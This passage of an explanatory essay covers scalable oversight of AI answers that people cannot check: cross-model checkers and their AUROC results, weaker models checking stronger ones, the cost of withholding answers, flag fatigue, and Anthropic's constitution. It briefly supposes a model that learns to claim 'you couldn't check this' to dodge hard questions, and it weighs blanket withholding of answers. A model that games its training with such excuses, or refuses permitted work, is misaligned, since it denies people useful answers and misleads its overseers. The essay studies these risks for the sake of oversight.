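The estimate needs more labels than ordinary marking to reach the same precision, almost four times as many at 70% accuracy with four options. But it lets a developer audit a model on questions no single person could answer, and a good result reduces the need for the overseer-limit trigger. The researchers also used the estimate to guide the automatic design of AI agents.

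The method provides much less information about any single answer. A specialist who doesn't rule it out is an overseer with a = 1 and b = 2/3. That verdict raises the answer's chance of being right only from 0.6 to 0.69, and releasing the answer with a penalty of 5 would lose 0.73 points on average. The method also fails if the right diagnosis isn't on the list, or if specialists confidently rule out conditions that the patient has.

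A second AI model can check an answer when no human specialist is available. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run the first model's answer through a second model and measure how unlikely each token is under that model. For example, if Llama answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, Qwen assigns "1942" a low probability, which suggests a mistake. The check takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text.

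On a broad multiple-choice test, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage was greatest when the first model made confident mistakes. With OLMo-7B answering and Qwen-7B checking, the measure scored 0.90, compared with 0.50 for OLMo-7B's own uncertainty. On trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty sometimes worked better. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

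On the multiple-choice test, success didn't depend on how much more accurate the checker was than the model it checked, so a peer with different training may be enough. But in the pairs that Gorbett and Jana highlight, the checker was always the more accurate model. A weaker checker might give a right answer a low probability just because it hasn't learned that answer. And a checker that learned the same mistake as the model from similar data won't give that mistake a low probability.

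Checkers can also stop working as questions get harder. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 question the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers before accepting or rejecting them. On one set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones, excluding cases where Sonnet changed its answer. Of the accepted answers, 94% were right, compared with 76% of all Sonnet's first answers.

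On the much harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Only 15% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 19% of all first answers, though the difference could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when checking GPT-5.5 on the same questions, accepting 73% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones. All these models are now outdated, but a developer can't assume that a checker that worked on one test will work on a harder one.

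Disagreement between models is therefore more useful to an unsure model than to an overseer. It can give the model a reason to recheck its answer, but the checker's verdict gives the overseer a reason to accept an answer only if someone has measured the checker's mistakes on comparable questions.

### What withholding costs

The overseer-limit trigger makes a model withhold answers where its abilities most exceed people's, which is also where its answers may be most valuable. In an earlier example, a model had high confidence in 500 answers that its overseer couldn't check. If 97% are right, withholding them all loses 485 right answers to avoid 15 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 32 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the model is overconfident and only 60% are right, withholding is worthwhile once a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times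 as much harm. The loss from the trigger therefore depends mostly on the share of these answers that are right, which nobody can measure directly.

Flagging answers that an overseer can't check, instead of withholding them, preserves some of their value. A chemist who can't confirm a model's theory about why a molecule should work can still make a small amount and test it. A company can try an unfamiliar piece of code on a copy of its data. Such trials partly check an answer where mistakes do little harm, although they may miss faults that appear only on a larger scale.

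Readers may start to ignore flags if a model uses them too often. If 97% of flagged answers are correct, someone who checks 30 of them will find about one mistake on average. After a few weeks, they may start accepting flagged answers without checking them. Developers could reserve flags for answers where a mistake would have serious consequences, and have software block the use of a flagged answer until someone records the result of a check.

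A model could also use the overseer's limits as an excuse. If training penalizes wrong answers but not "you couldn't check this", the model may learn to say it whenever a question is hard. Requiring the model to name a specific check makes the excuse easier to expose, because somebody can carry out that check on a sample of the withheld answers.

Stating high confidence creates a different risk, since an overseer who can't judge an answer may defer to the model. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and an overseer judges a fifth of all the answers perfectly and accepts the rest. They will probably reject about 20 of the 100 wrong answers, so their verdict is correct about 92% of the time. That figure is a misleading measure of oversight, because accepting every answer would have given 90%, and the overseer still accepts about 80 of the 100 wrong answers.

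Recchia and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias*, found signs of this problem in two experiments with people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. The simple forms of assistance they tested gave no overall advantage. In the second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. They recommend testing whether a method of oversight works better than deferring to the model. By that standard, a message that persuades a cardiologist to trust the analysis hasn't made it checkable, so the request for a statistician and the attached code are more useful than the 97%.

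### What published norms ask of models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models supports parts of both responses. Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and to express no more or less confidence than it has. It also notes that Claude may need to take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight, because it works so fast and, in some areas, so skilfully. When Claude helps develop other AI systems, Anthropic wants it to put heavy weight on keeping its work legible to people.

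Anthropic also wants people to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they have, even when Claude has better evidence. Anthropic makes this point about an AI that acts against its overseers' wishes because it is sure it knows best. But the reasoning also applies to a confident answer that nobody can check, because the overseer can't see what justifies the confidence.

The constitution doesn't tell Claude to withhold an answer merely because its reader can't check it. Anthropic also warns against treating an unhelpful response as automatically safe. A model that followed this guidance would probably give the cardiologist its conclusion, flag the step nobody had checked and attach the code. It would probably withhold its answer only if acting on a mistake could do serious harm.
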